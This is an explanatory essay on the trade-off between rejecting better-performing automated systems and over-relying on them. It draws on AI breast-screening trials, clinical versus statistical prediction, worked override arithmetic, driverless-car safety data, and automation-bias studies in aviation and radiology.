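# The cost of rejecting automated systems that perform better, and how it trades against over-reliance

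## Using automated advice too little and too much

People can make two errors with advice from an automated system. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice, or not using the system at all, when following it would have given a better result. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong and the person could have done better alone. Older research on these errors deals with cockpits, ships and factories, and newer work adds hiring, lending and medicine. Correcting one error can easily worsen the other. Doctors who are told they trust their software too much will reject more of its advice, including more of the good advice if they can't tell it from the bad.

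Breast screening is a concrete example of this choice. In Britain and Sweden, two specialists routinely read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. About half had the standard double reading. For the rest, AI software sorted the images into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of the women without cancer got the all-clear. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced with the software and 1.76 without. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial only needed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

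A health service with this result can adopt the software or wait for more evidence, and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is waiting. In November 2026 British researchers started their own trial, EDITH, which will take three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its entry in ISRCTN, a public registry of clinical studies, lists a planned 660,000 women at about 30 centres, with one arm that keeps the usual two readers. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that at least one radiologist will still read every image, and that the NHS will change its practice only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the present method.

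Either waiting or adopting now could be a mistake. If the Swedish gain holds in Britain, three more years of reading scans without the software will miss cancers it would have helped to find. Waiting will also tie up specialists who could be released to help other patients, hundreds of them according to the estimate in the University of Warwick's *Warwick professor to lead cutting edge trial using AI*. If the gain does not hold, because the software, the women or the radiologists differ, a quick switch will have replaced a working routine with a worse one.

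### Use, misuse and disuse

The standard terms date from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into four categories. *Use* is an operator's choice to turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, which Parasuraman and Riley found was commonly caused by false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects human performance, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse. Later authors mostly call misuse "over-reliance" and disuse "under-reliance".

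Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of over-reliance and one of under-reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See add that reliance comes in degrees, since an operator may rely on some modes of a complex system and ignore others.

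*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* traces relying on automation too little and relying on it too much to the same three causes. An operator may not notice that there is a choice between automated and manual control, may misjudge how well each would do, or may knowingly pick the one with the worse expected outcome.

Three further terms describe tendencies in people. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight because it is said to come from an algorithm. Experiments have found both aversion and appreciation, depending on the setting. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output, or to miss problems it does not flag, despite evidence to the contrary. These tendencies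 do not always lead to errors, since someone with a strong aversion to algorithms will do well to ignore a bad one.

Under-reliance and over-reliance, as defined above, depend on results. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, instead defines under-reliance as rejecting useful AI *despite credible evidence* that it performs well. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about a single case. A doctor who overrules an alert for sound reasons and turns out to be wrong has under-relied by the first definition but not by the second. Over many cases, luck evens out and the conclusions differ less.

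The ideal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)* divides this into the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and the ability to act on that distinction. A person with both can reach complementarity, where the person and system together do better than either alone.

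### Adopting a system and overriding it

Using an automated system involves two kinds of decision. The first is adoption, the choice of whether to have the system at all. In breast screening, the health service makes this choice once, based on evidence from thousands of women. The second is whether to override the system, which means departing from its recommendation in a particular case. A radiologist makes this choice many times a week, each time about a single image. The health service can be right to adopt the software even if its radiologists are sometimes right to override it.

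People can also err in opposite directions on the two decisions. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, compared experiments in which students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. In one experiment, students saw the answer of an automated "contrast detector" before giving their own. They knew that the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. They erred on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, so they were more likely to make a mistake by following it than by ignoring it.

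In the companion experiments, students gave their own answer first and then saw the detector's. At the end, they were offered cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten random slides and had to choose whether to be scored on their own answers or the detector's. Even among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own. Similar people doing the same task relied too much on the detector when they decided slide by slide, but rejected it when they had to choose once. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute this to timing. They argue that an answer that arrives first can serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a phrase they take from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. They may be right, but the timing and the type of decision changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

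### Better than what, and by what measure

Judging whether either decision was a mistake requires comparing the system with what people would do without it. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that an aid's reliability means little without a standard of performance to compare it with. An aid that is right 90% of the time is a good guide for someone who is right 80% of the time but a poor one for someone who is right 95% of the time. The Swedish trial used standard double reading by radiologists as the comparison. The same software might look even better against a single reader, but both it and every radiologist would fall short of an imaginary reader who never misses a cancer.

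The comparison also requires a measure of harm. In Sweden, AI-supported screening found more cancers without raising more false alarms, so it is easy to judge it better. If it had also called back many more healthy women, nobody could call it better or worse without first deciding how many extra false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

### A thousand cases

The accuracy of the final decisions depends heavily on which recommendations a person overrides. Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the system gets 900 right and the person gets 800 right. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both are then right in 720 cases (90% of 800) and both wrong in 20 (10% of 200). Only the system is right in 180 cases, and only the person in 80. The person can override the system only in these 260 cases, where their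 answers differ.

| What the person does | Overrides | Correct overrides | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ignores the system | 260 | 80 | 200 |
| Overrides a random half of the disagreements | 130 | 40 | 150 |
| Overrides only where the system is wrong | 80 | 80 | 20 |

The 20 errors in the last row are the cases where both are wrong. No override can reach them, because nothing signals a problem.

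A simple rule generates the whole table. Start from always following the system, and let the person make *k* overrides, of which a share *p* are correct. Each correct override removes an error, so *pk* errors disappear. Each incorrect one replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so (1 − *p*)*k* new errors arise. The error count changes by

(1 − *p*)*k* − *pk* = *k*(1 − 2*p*).

Overriding breaks even at *p* = ½. Above that, every additional override at the same success rate helps, and below it every one hurts. (With three or more possible answers, some overrides swap one wrong answer for another and leave the count as it was, so the break-even share drops below one half.)

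When the two answers differ, the person in the example is right in only 80 of 260 cases, or 31%, well below the half needed to break even. Overriding at random therefore increases errors, and 130 overrides at that rate add 50. Since the system is right in 180 of the disagreements and wrong in 80, the person reduces errors only by being more than 180/80 = 2.25 times as likely to override when the system is wrong as when it is right. Someone who overrides 60 of the system's 80 correctable errors and 40 of its 180 correct answers makes 100 overrides with *p* = 0.6 and reduces the errors from 100 to 80, which is a modest amount of complementarity.

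The required ratio rises as the system improves. If the system gets 950 cases right and the person still gets 800, the system is right in 190 disagreements and the person in 40, so the ratio goes from 2.25 to 4.75. The benefit of overriding also depends on how often the two err on the same cases, and both may get hard cases wrong. If the person is also wrong in all 100 of the original system's error cases, no override can help. With no shared errors, choosing the right answer in every disagreement would remove every error.

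The example also shows why counting caught errors is a bad way to judge an overseer. The person who ignores the system corrects all 80 of its correctable errors and still has the worst total in the table. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed (2026)* therefore recommends that tests of AI use measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

Error rates can mislead in a similar way. In the soldier-spotting experiment, the students' error rate was twice as high when the detector was wrong, but over-reliance could still cause fewer errors than rejecting good advice, because a good detector is seldom wrong. If the two rates, taken as plain frequencies, hold for a detector that is right 90% of the time, then 1,000 slides yield 27 errors from following it (0.27 × 100) and 117 from rejecting it (0.13 × 900). If they hold for a detector that is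 right 60% of the time, following it causes more errors (108) than rejecting it (78). The same problem affects comparisons in *AI, Take the Wheel (2026)*, a study of teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. These percentages have different bases, so the larger one may not represent more lost answers.

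### When one error costs more

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that a miss (answering "no" when the truth is "yes") does nine times the harm of a false alarm. Suppose also that the true answer is "yes" in half of the 1,000 cases, and that the system and the person are each as accurate on "yes" cases as on "no" cases.

| What the person does | Misses | False alarms | Errors | Harm |
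|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 50 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Overrides a random half of the disagreements | 75 | 75 | 150 | 750 |
| Overrides only to turn "no" into "yes" | 10 | 140 | 150 | 230 |
| Overrides only to turn "yes" into "no" | 140 | 10 | 150 | 1,270 |

Three of these policies each produce 150 errors, but their harm ranges from 230 to 1,270. One of them makes 50% more errors than following the system but does less than half the harm. A study that counted only errors would class that policy's overrides as under-reliance.

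The break-even rule then depends on the harm of a miss, *M*, and the harm of a false alarm, *F*. Changing a "no" to a "yes" prevents *M* when the person is right and causes *F* when the person is wrong, so it reduces expected harm when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, these overrides need to be right more than one time in ten. Overrides that change a "yes" to a "no" need to be right more than nine times in ten.

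Whether to raise the alarm when in doubt also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the truth is "yes" in 100 of the 1,000 cases instead of 500, and nothing else changes. Following the system now gives 10 misses and 90 false alarms, for a harm of 180. Turning every disputed "no" into a "yes", previously the best of the four policies, leaves 2 misses but 252 false alarms, for a harm of 270. Only 8 of the 170 overrides are correct, under 5%, and more than 10% would still have to be correct for overriding to reduce harm.

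The condition is even rarer in British breast screening, where fewer than 1% of images show signs of cancer, according to figures Zhang reports. At 1%, the system in this example would raise 108 alarms in 1,000 cases, and 99 of them would be false. Parasuraman and Riley thought much disuse begins when designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is. Operators then stop responding after enough false alarms.

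### Four positions

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about which error deserves more attention. Some hold that refusing a system that does better than the people it would assist or replace causes avoidable harm and is a failure like any other. Others see the greater danger in blind trust, since people who lean on a system stop checking it and miss its mistakes. Others object that refusal can be right even when the system scores better, because a score may leave out values such as dignity and a person's control over decisions about their own life. And some reject any general ranking of the two errors and want people to decide case by case when to rely on a system, an approach that depends entirely on their ability to tell its good advice from its bad.

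## The case that rejecting a better system is a failure

Suppose Sweden had always screened for breast cancer with AI support, and someone proposed switching to two radiologists reading every image unaided. Radiologists would have more work and catch fewer cancers, and an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve the change. Yet a health service that already uses two readers and declines the software gets the same results, and it usually gets credit for caution. People who think under-reliance is a failure like any other start from this comparison. Keeping the old routine is also a decision, and a missed tumour harms the patient just as much under an old routine as under a new one.

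The view applies only where a system does better than whatever would happen without it, so being new or automated is not enough. On this view, people who refuse such a system owe a good reason to those harmed by the refusal. Someone can accept this and still doubt that the law should compel anyone to use the system. The evidence that better systems exist and that experts turn them down is much older than modern AI.

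### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from information about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the information, perhaps with colleagues, and makes a judgment. In the statistical or "mechanical" method, a fixed formula combines the information. The dispute is only about how to combine the information, since both methods can draw on human observation. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, list interviewers' ratings and life histories among the data that either method may use.

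Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria were. They covered outcomes such as success in training, return to crime and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the formula predicted the outcome about as well as the experts or better.

By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the question in the journal *Science*, there were nearly 100 such studies. For a fair comparison, they required that the expert and the formula use the same data, and that the formula be tested on new cases, because any formula looks good on the cases used to build it. In one of their examples, from Lewis Goldberg's work, 29 judges classified 861 psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. A rule that added three of the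 scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

They explain results like this by noting that a formula gives the same answer to the same data every time, whereas experts' judgments vary with fatigue and with the cases they saw last. Experts also seldom learn how their forecasts turned out, so it is hard for them to discover which clues deserve the most weight.

Grove and Meehl later counted 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate than the experts in 64, about as accurate in another 64, and clearly less accurate in eight. A 2000 meta-analysis of studies of health and behaviour, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The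 advantage held across different kinds of judge and levels of experience. Experts did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, which is evidence against the view that meeting the person gives them an advantage over the formula.

In about half of these studies, then, rejecting the formula would have reduced accuracy little or not at all, though it might have taken more time and money. The argument for the formula is that someone who didn't know which method was better would have lost noticeable accuracy in 64 of the 136 studies by choosing the expert, but in only eight by choosing the formula. Researchers can only compare the two methods where somebody eventually records a clear outcome, however, and a formula that does well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

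In 1986 Meehl concluded from the record that it was unethical to forecast something important about a student, a criminal or a depressed patient by the less accurate method while charging more for it. He thought it was a poor excuse that the method felt warmer to the person making the forecast.

### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override a formula when they know something it leaves out. In his famous example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone sensible would ignore it after learning that the professor had just broken a leg.

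This override is safe because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and a person in a large cast will almost certainly stay at home. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare for its data to have contained many. Most exceptions that clinicians claim are different. A psychologist who sets a forecast aside because the patient "seems motivated" is relying on an impression that a colleague may not share, and motivation is only loosely connected with the outcome. The formula may also have accounted for motivation already through the patient's other answers.

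Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions to it, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Every patient is unusual in some way, so a clinician who looks for a reason to depart from the formula will find one. They cited an experiment by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule was right in 83% of new cases. Without the rule, inexperienced clinicians were right in 63% and experienced ones in 58%. Among other clinicians, who saw the rule's answer before deciding, the inexperienced were right in 68% and the experienced in 75%. All of them could have scored 83% by copying the rule. The experienced group made 25 errors per 100 cases and the rule made 17, so their bad overrides must have outnumbered their good ones by eight per 100 cases.

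Dawes and colleagues suspected that clinicians who overrode the formula less often might beat it, but nobody had tested this properly at the time. Later studies of judges, managers and radiologists bear on the same question. Either way, the broken-leg example limits the case against refusal, because it gives people a reason to depart from a system in a particular case, though not to do without it altogether.

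### What a delay costs

The loss from declining a better system for a while is a simple product:

cost of delay = (error rate without the system − error rate with it) × cases per period × harm per error × length of the delay.

Each term is easy to get wrong. The error rate without the system has to reflect what would actually happen, which may be care from a tired doctor at the end of a shift, or no doctor at all. The number of cases has to include only those the system would reach during the delay, which may be far fewer than all the cases in a country. If a system changes both misses and false alarms, each kind of error needs its own calculation, with its own harm. Delaying a system that would have improved through use does more harm than the formula indicates, because the first term grows over time.

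The formula also assumes that the system is better. One objection is that nobody can be certain of this in advance, so it is prudent to wait for the evidence. That is sometimes right, and a little algebra shows when.

Let *q* be the chance that the system is better, in which case it prevents *a* harms a year. Otherwise it is worse and causes *b* additional harms a year. Once adopted, it will stay in use for *H* years. A trial lasting *T* years would settle which it is. Adopting now, for good, prevents an expected *H*[*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*] harms. Waiting for the trial and adopting only a system that passes prevents (*H* − *T*)*qa*. Waiting is therefore better when

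*H*(1 − *q*)*b* > *Tqa*.

The left side is the expected harm of keeping a bad system for its whole life, and the right side is the expected benefit lost during the trial. If the system would stay in use for 12 years and *a* and *b* are equal, an 80% chance that it is better justifies a trial of up to three years. With a 95% chance, the limit falls to just under eight months.

This calculation assumes that adoption is permanent. The service might instead be able to adopt the system now, learn just as much by watching the results, and withdraw it after *T* years if it proves worse. Adopting now would then beat waiting by *T*[*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*], which is positive whenever the expected benefit is positive. Uncertainty about which is better would no longer be a reason to wait, because people exposed to present practice are also taking a risk.

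The objection is strongest, then, where adoption is hard to undo, as when a hospital lays off half its specialists and can't easily rehire them. It is also strong where a system could fail in a way far worse than anything it prevents (a large *b*), and where the only evidence comes from the seller, since *q* is then probably lower than it looks. Ordinary use may also fail to show whether the system works, because there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. A randomised rollout deals with that last problem, and less is lost than by waiting, since some people get the system while the rest provide the comparison.

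### The Swedish trial, worked through

Gommers and colleagues compared radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. Their results therefore support adopting the software as part of a radiologist's work, but don't show what would happen if the software read the images alone.

The share of cancers caught at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, or 67 more for every 1,000 cancers. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031) and was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. It appeared for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

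Estimating the effect of a delay requires detection rates per woman screened. The percentages give the share of all known cancers that screening caught. The rest were "interval cancers", found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Those shares and the interval cancer rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. In a programme that screens a million women a year, a three-year delay would then mean about 4,300 fewer cancers found at screening.

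But the harm per error is much less certain. The fall in interval cancers, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, amounts to only about 630 fewer interval cancers over the same three years, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which is roughly 1,850 fewer to 950 more.

The gap between 4,300 and 630 suggests that most of the additional cancers found with the software would not have surfaced within two years, since random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Some would have appeared later, and finding them early may have saved a life or spared a woman harsher treatment. Others might never have caused trouble, and finding those led to treatment the women didn't need. The trial cannot distinguish between these two kinds of cancer. The breakdown of interval cancers is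 somewhat encouraging. The group screened with AI had fewer invasive ones (75 against 89), fewer larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) and fewer of the subtypes that tend to be more aggressive (43 against 59), though Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

On balance, the Swedish results favour adoption, but Britain has decided to spend three years on its own trial. In the 12-year example above, a three-year wait is too long for someone who is 95% sure that the Swedish result will carry over, and just about defensible for someone who is 80% sure. The disagreement is about how similar the two countries' screening programmes are. The British trial does give the software to some of the women who take part, so the delay does not affect everyone.

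### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting for perfection

The best-known estimate of the harm that caution might cause concerns driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND asked whether the United States should allow these cars on sale when they are slightly safer than the average driver, or wait until they are nearly perfect. Their model projects road deaths from several assumptions, including how fast the cars improve, how fast people switch to them and whether people drive more as a result. Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

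| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer than drivers | by 2035 | from the start |
| Cars cover 80% of all miles | after 40 years | after 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves found that introducing autonomous vehicles early, when they are 10% better than human drivers, saved more lives over the long term in every future they tested, and over the short term in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that they also tested a standard of 75% better than human drivers, which again saved fewer lives in the long term than the 10% standard.

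Only a small part of the 520,000-life difference comes from the cars being 10% safer than human drivers. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars had covered every mile that year and been 10% safer, they would have saved about 3,700 lives. Over a 20-year delay, that is at most 74,000 lives, if the yearly toll stays the same. The rest of the difference comes from assuming that an early start lets the cars improve and spread sooner. RAND's case depends on those two assumptions, and almost a decade later there is a good deal of evidence to test them against.

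The self-driving cars that arrived were much safer than those in RAND's early scenario. Waymo, a robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which is about three crashes instead of an expected 58.

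These are the company's own calculations, but independent researchers reached a similar result using a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Driverless-car companies must report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers don't, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for these crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes.

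In individual cities, Waymo's measured advantage depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, after adjusting for unreported crashes and for the denser streets where its cars work. Teoh and colleagues used police records for the whole urban area, including Oakland, and got 1.27. Waymo's rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below the higher benchmark and about half the lower one. Waymo does better on either benchmark, but the exact percentage deserves little weight. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* also reports that Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers in Austin, on a small sample.

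RAND's model counts deaths, however, and there is still little evidence on deaths. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were in about one fatal crash for every 45 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in 50 million could easily be luck. Both comparisons also exclude freeways, and none of Waymo's cities gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. None of this evidence extends to other companies' cars.

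The assumption that cars improve quickly as they cover more miles looks less secure. An earlier study found that Google's cars had 64% fewer crashes than human drivers, and another found that Waymo's had 55% fewer, so the latest figure of 68% is not much higher. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 220 million miles, and the figure was the same 51 million miles later. Maintaining that rate while moving into new cities is an achievement. But Waymo reached it with a small fleet, without first selling millions of mediocre cars to the public. That weakens RAND's argument that cars need wide use to become safe. It also weakens the case for a long wait, because cars that meet the 75% standard on injuries were on the road well before 2040.

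Adoption has been far slower than in RAND's early scenario. Waymo now drives roughly 200 million miles a year, or about one in every 16,000 of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive. Its cars have 0.20 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than its benchmark, so the cost-of-delay formula gives 40 fewer crashes a year at that mileage. Waymo estimated that it prevents one every eight days, or about 46 a year. A year-long ban at the present scale would therefore result in about 40 to 46 more serious-injury crashes. The hundreds of thousands of lives saved in RAND's projection depend on growth that has hardly begun, and a rule that slowed this growth would do far more harm than a temporary ban on today's fleet.

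Crash rates per mile also leave out how many miles a trip takes. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, then one with 68% fewer crashes per mile has only 36% fewer per passenger mile than someone driving their own car. A robotaxi that was just 10% safer per mile would have 80% *more*. (The penalty is smaller where robotaxis replace taxis with human drivers, which also drive around empty.) Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that added traffic could shrink or reverse the benefit. The record so far is therefore a good argument for letting a service like Waymo's grow, but not for admitting any car that beats the average driver by 10%.

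Kalra also had reservations about recommending the 10% standard. She thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry and lead to the most deaths of all. Something like this has since happened to individual companies. According to Teoh and colleagues, one crash each was enough to shut down the programmes at Uber and Cruise. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and states that this had no influence on the report.

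### Victims nobody can name

These losses get little attention partly because nobody knows who suffers them. When a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo estimates that its cars have also avoided 87 crashes that would have injured pedestrians, but those pedestrians don't know they might have been hurt. In a city without the service, people are injured in such crashes, but they and their families have no reason to connect the injuries with a decision about driverless cars.

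Accident counts make this worse as a system spreads. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported in the headline that the company's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled, although the fleet had grown, the rate per mile had fallen and most of the crashes were minor. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state road-safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

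Economists have long made the same argument about medicines. Milton and Rose Friedman argued that an official who wants to keep the job will delay drugs too much, even with no ill will towards patients. If the official approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, the victims and their doctors can trace the harm back to the approval. But if the official holds up a good drug for several years, the patients who die in the meantime die of their disease, and hardly anyone blames the regulator.

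The harm from such delays can be very large. Mandel, Popovian and Winegarden (2024), in *Quantifying the Economic and Health Benefits from Rapid-Development COVID-19 Vaccines and Boosters*, estimate that the vaccines saved 2.9 million lives and prevented 12.5 million hospital stays. Their estimate comes from a deliberately simple framework, and it measures the vaccines' total benefit, which is larger than the harm any particular delay would have caused. The vaccines are a good example of how valuable speed can be, but that speed came from testing quickly, and they still went through large randomised trials before the public received them.

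Moral psychology points the same way as the official's incentives. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite research in which people assign less blame for harmful inaction than for harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. They think this helps to explain why worries about military AI centre on automation bias, and they describe a case in which rejecting a machine's output led to disaster. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment.

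The US Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the plane climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending and had sent a military one. The investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might explain the difference. If so, the crew misread a correct system more than they considered its answer and rejected it. Either way, they would have done better to act on what the system had recorded. The case is unusual because investigators had recordings that could establish this, and a reason to examine them, since the error ended in a missile launch.

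## The case that blind trust is the greater danger

Fifteen years after the *Vincennes* disaster, American missile crews made the opposite mistake and trusted an automated system too much. During the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries fired on two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed three airmen. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) write in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the operators followed the system's automatic classification of the planes as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

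People who regard over-reliance as the greater danger accept that automated systems often do better than people, but they worry that nobody can see when a person has stopped thinking. A manager can detect too much overriding by comparing the recorded disagreements with the results. However, a person who has stopped checking leaves the same record as one who checked every case and agreed, so the lapse may come to light only after a disaster. On this view, the problem gets worse as systems improve.

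### How people lose the ability to check

A radiologist who reads 50 images a day with software that errs on one image in ten will encounter about five errors a day. If the software errs on one image in a thousand, that falls to one a month. Few people can keep searching carefully for something that turns up once a month, especially when each search takes as long as it did when errors were common.

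The remaining errors are also harder to spot. A crude program might report an impossible number, which anyone would question, while a good one is more likely to copy a real number from the wrong column.

Two doctors working alone will often make mistakes on different patients, but everyone who uses the same software gets the same wrong answer about the same kind of patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a commercial program that used patients' past costs to decide who needed extra care. American hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program picked too few Black patients. By industry estimates, programs of this type cover about 200 million Americans a year. A doctor who sees one patient at a time could hardly notice such a pattern.

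Finally, people who rarely do a task may lose the skill they would need to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away routine work and leaves the operator to handle emergencies, which require skills that only routine work maintains.

Declining vigilance matters most when a system that normally works well suddenly stops doing so. Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases and people catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of cases end badly. If the system improves to a 1% error rate and people stop checking altogether, only 1% of cases end badly, so the results are still better than before. But if a fault then pushes the error rate back up to 10%, every error gets through and 10% of cases end badly, five times as many as when people were checking.

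### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system has not flagged.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, reported errors of commission in a flight simulation. Pilots had to deal with an engine fire, and an electronic checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots did so, even though cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the fair measure of the electronic checklist's harm is the difference of 50 percentage points.

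Later experiments compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, used a basic flight simulator and 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today (2000). Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. *Automation*, a NASA-funded report on a similar comparison, found that the aid caused errors of omission but modestly improved performance on all the events where it did not err, a benefit that later accounts tend to leave out.

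Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people never look at the contrary evidence, and strong when they see it and follow the system anyway. They classify the Patriot crews' bias as strong. Putting the evidence in plain view will help only people who would otherwise not have looked.

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews found errors of omission among ten breast-screening readers in Britain's NHS, who read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. Such a drop could also undermine double reading. If two unaided readers each miss 29% of these cancers and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 8%. If they use the same software and each misses 61%, both will miss about 37% on the same assumption. Both figures would probably be higher in practice,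 because some tumours are hard for everyone to see.

Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment Sánchez also reviews, found errors of commission among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

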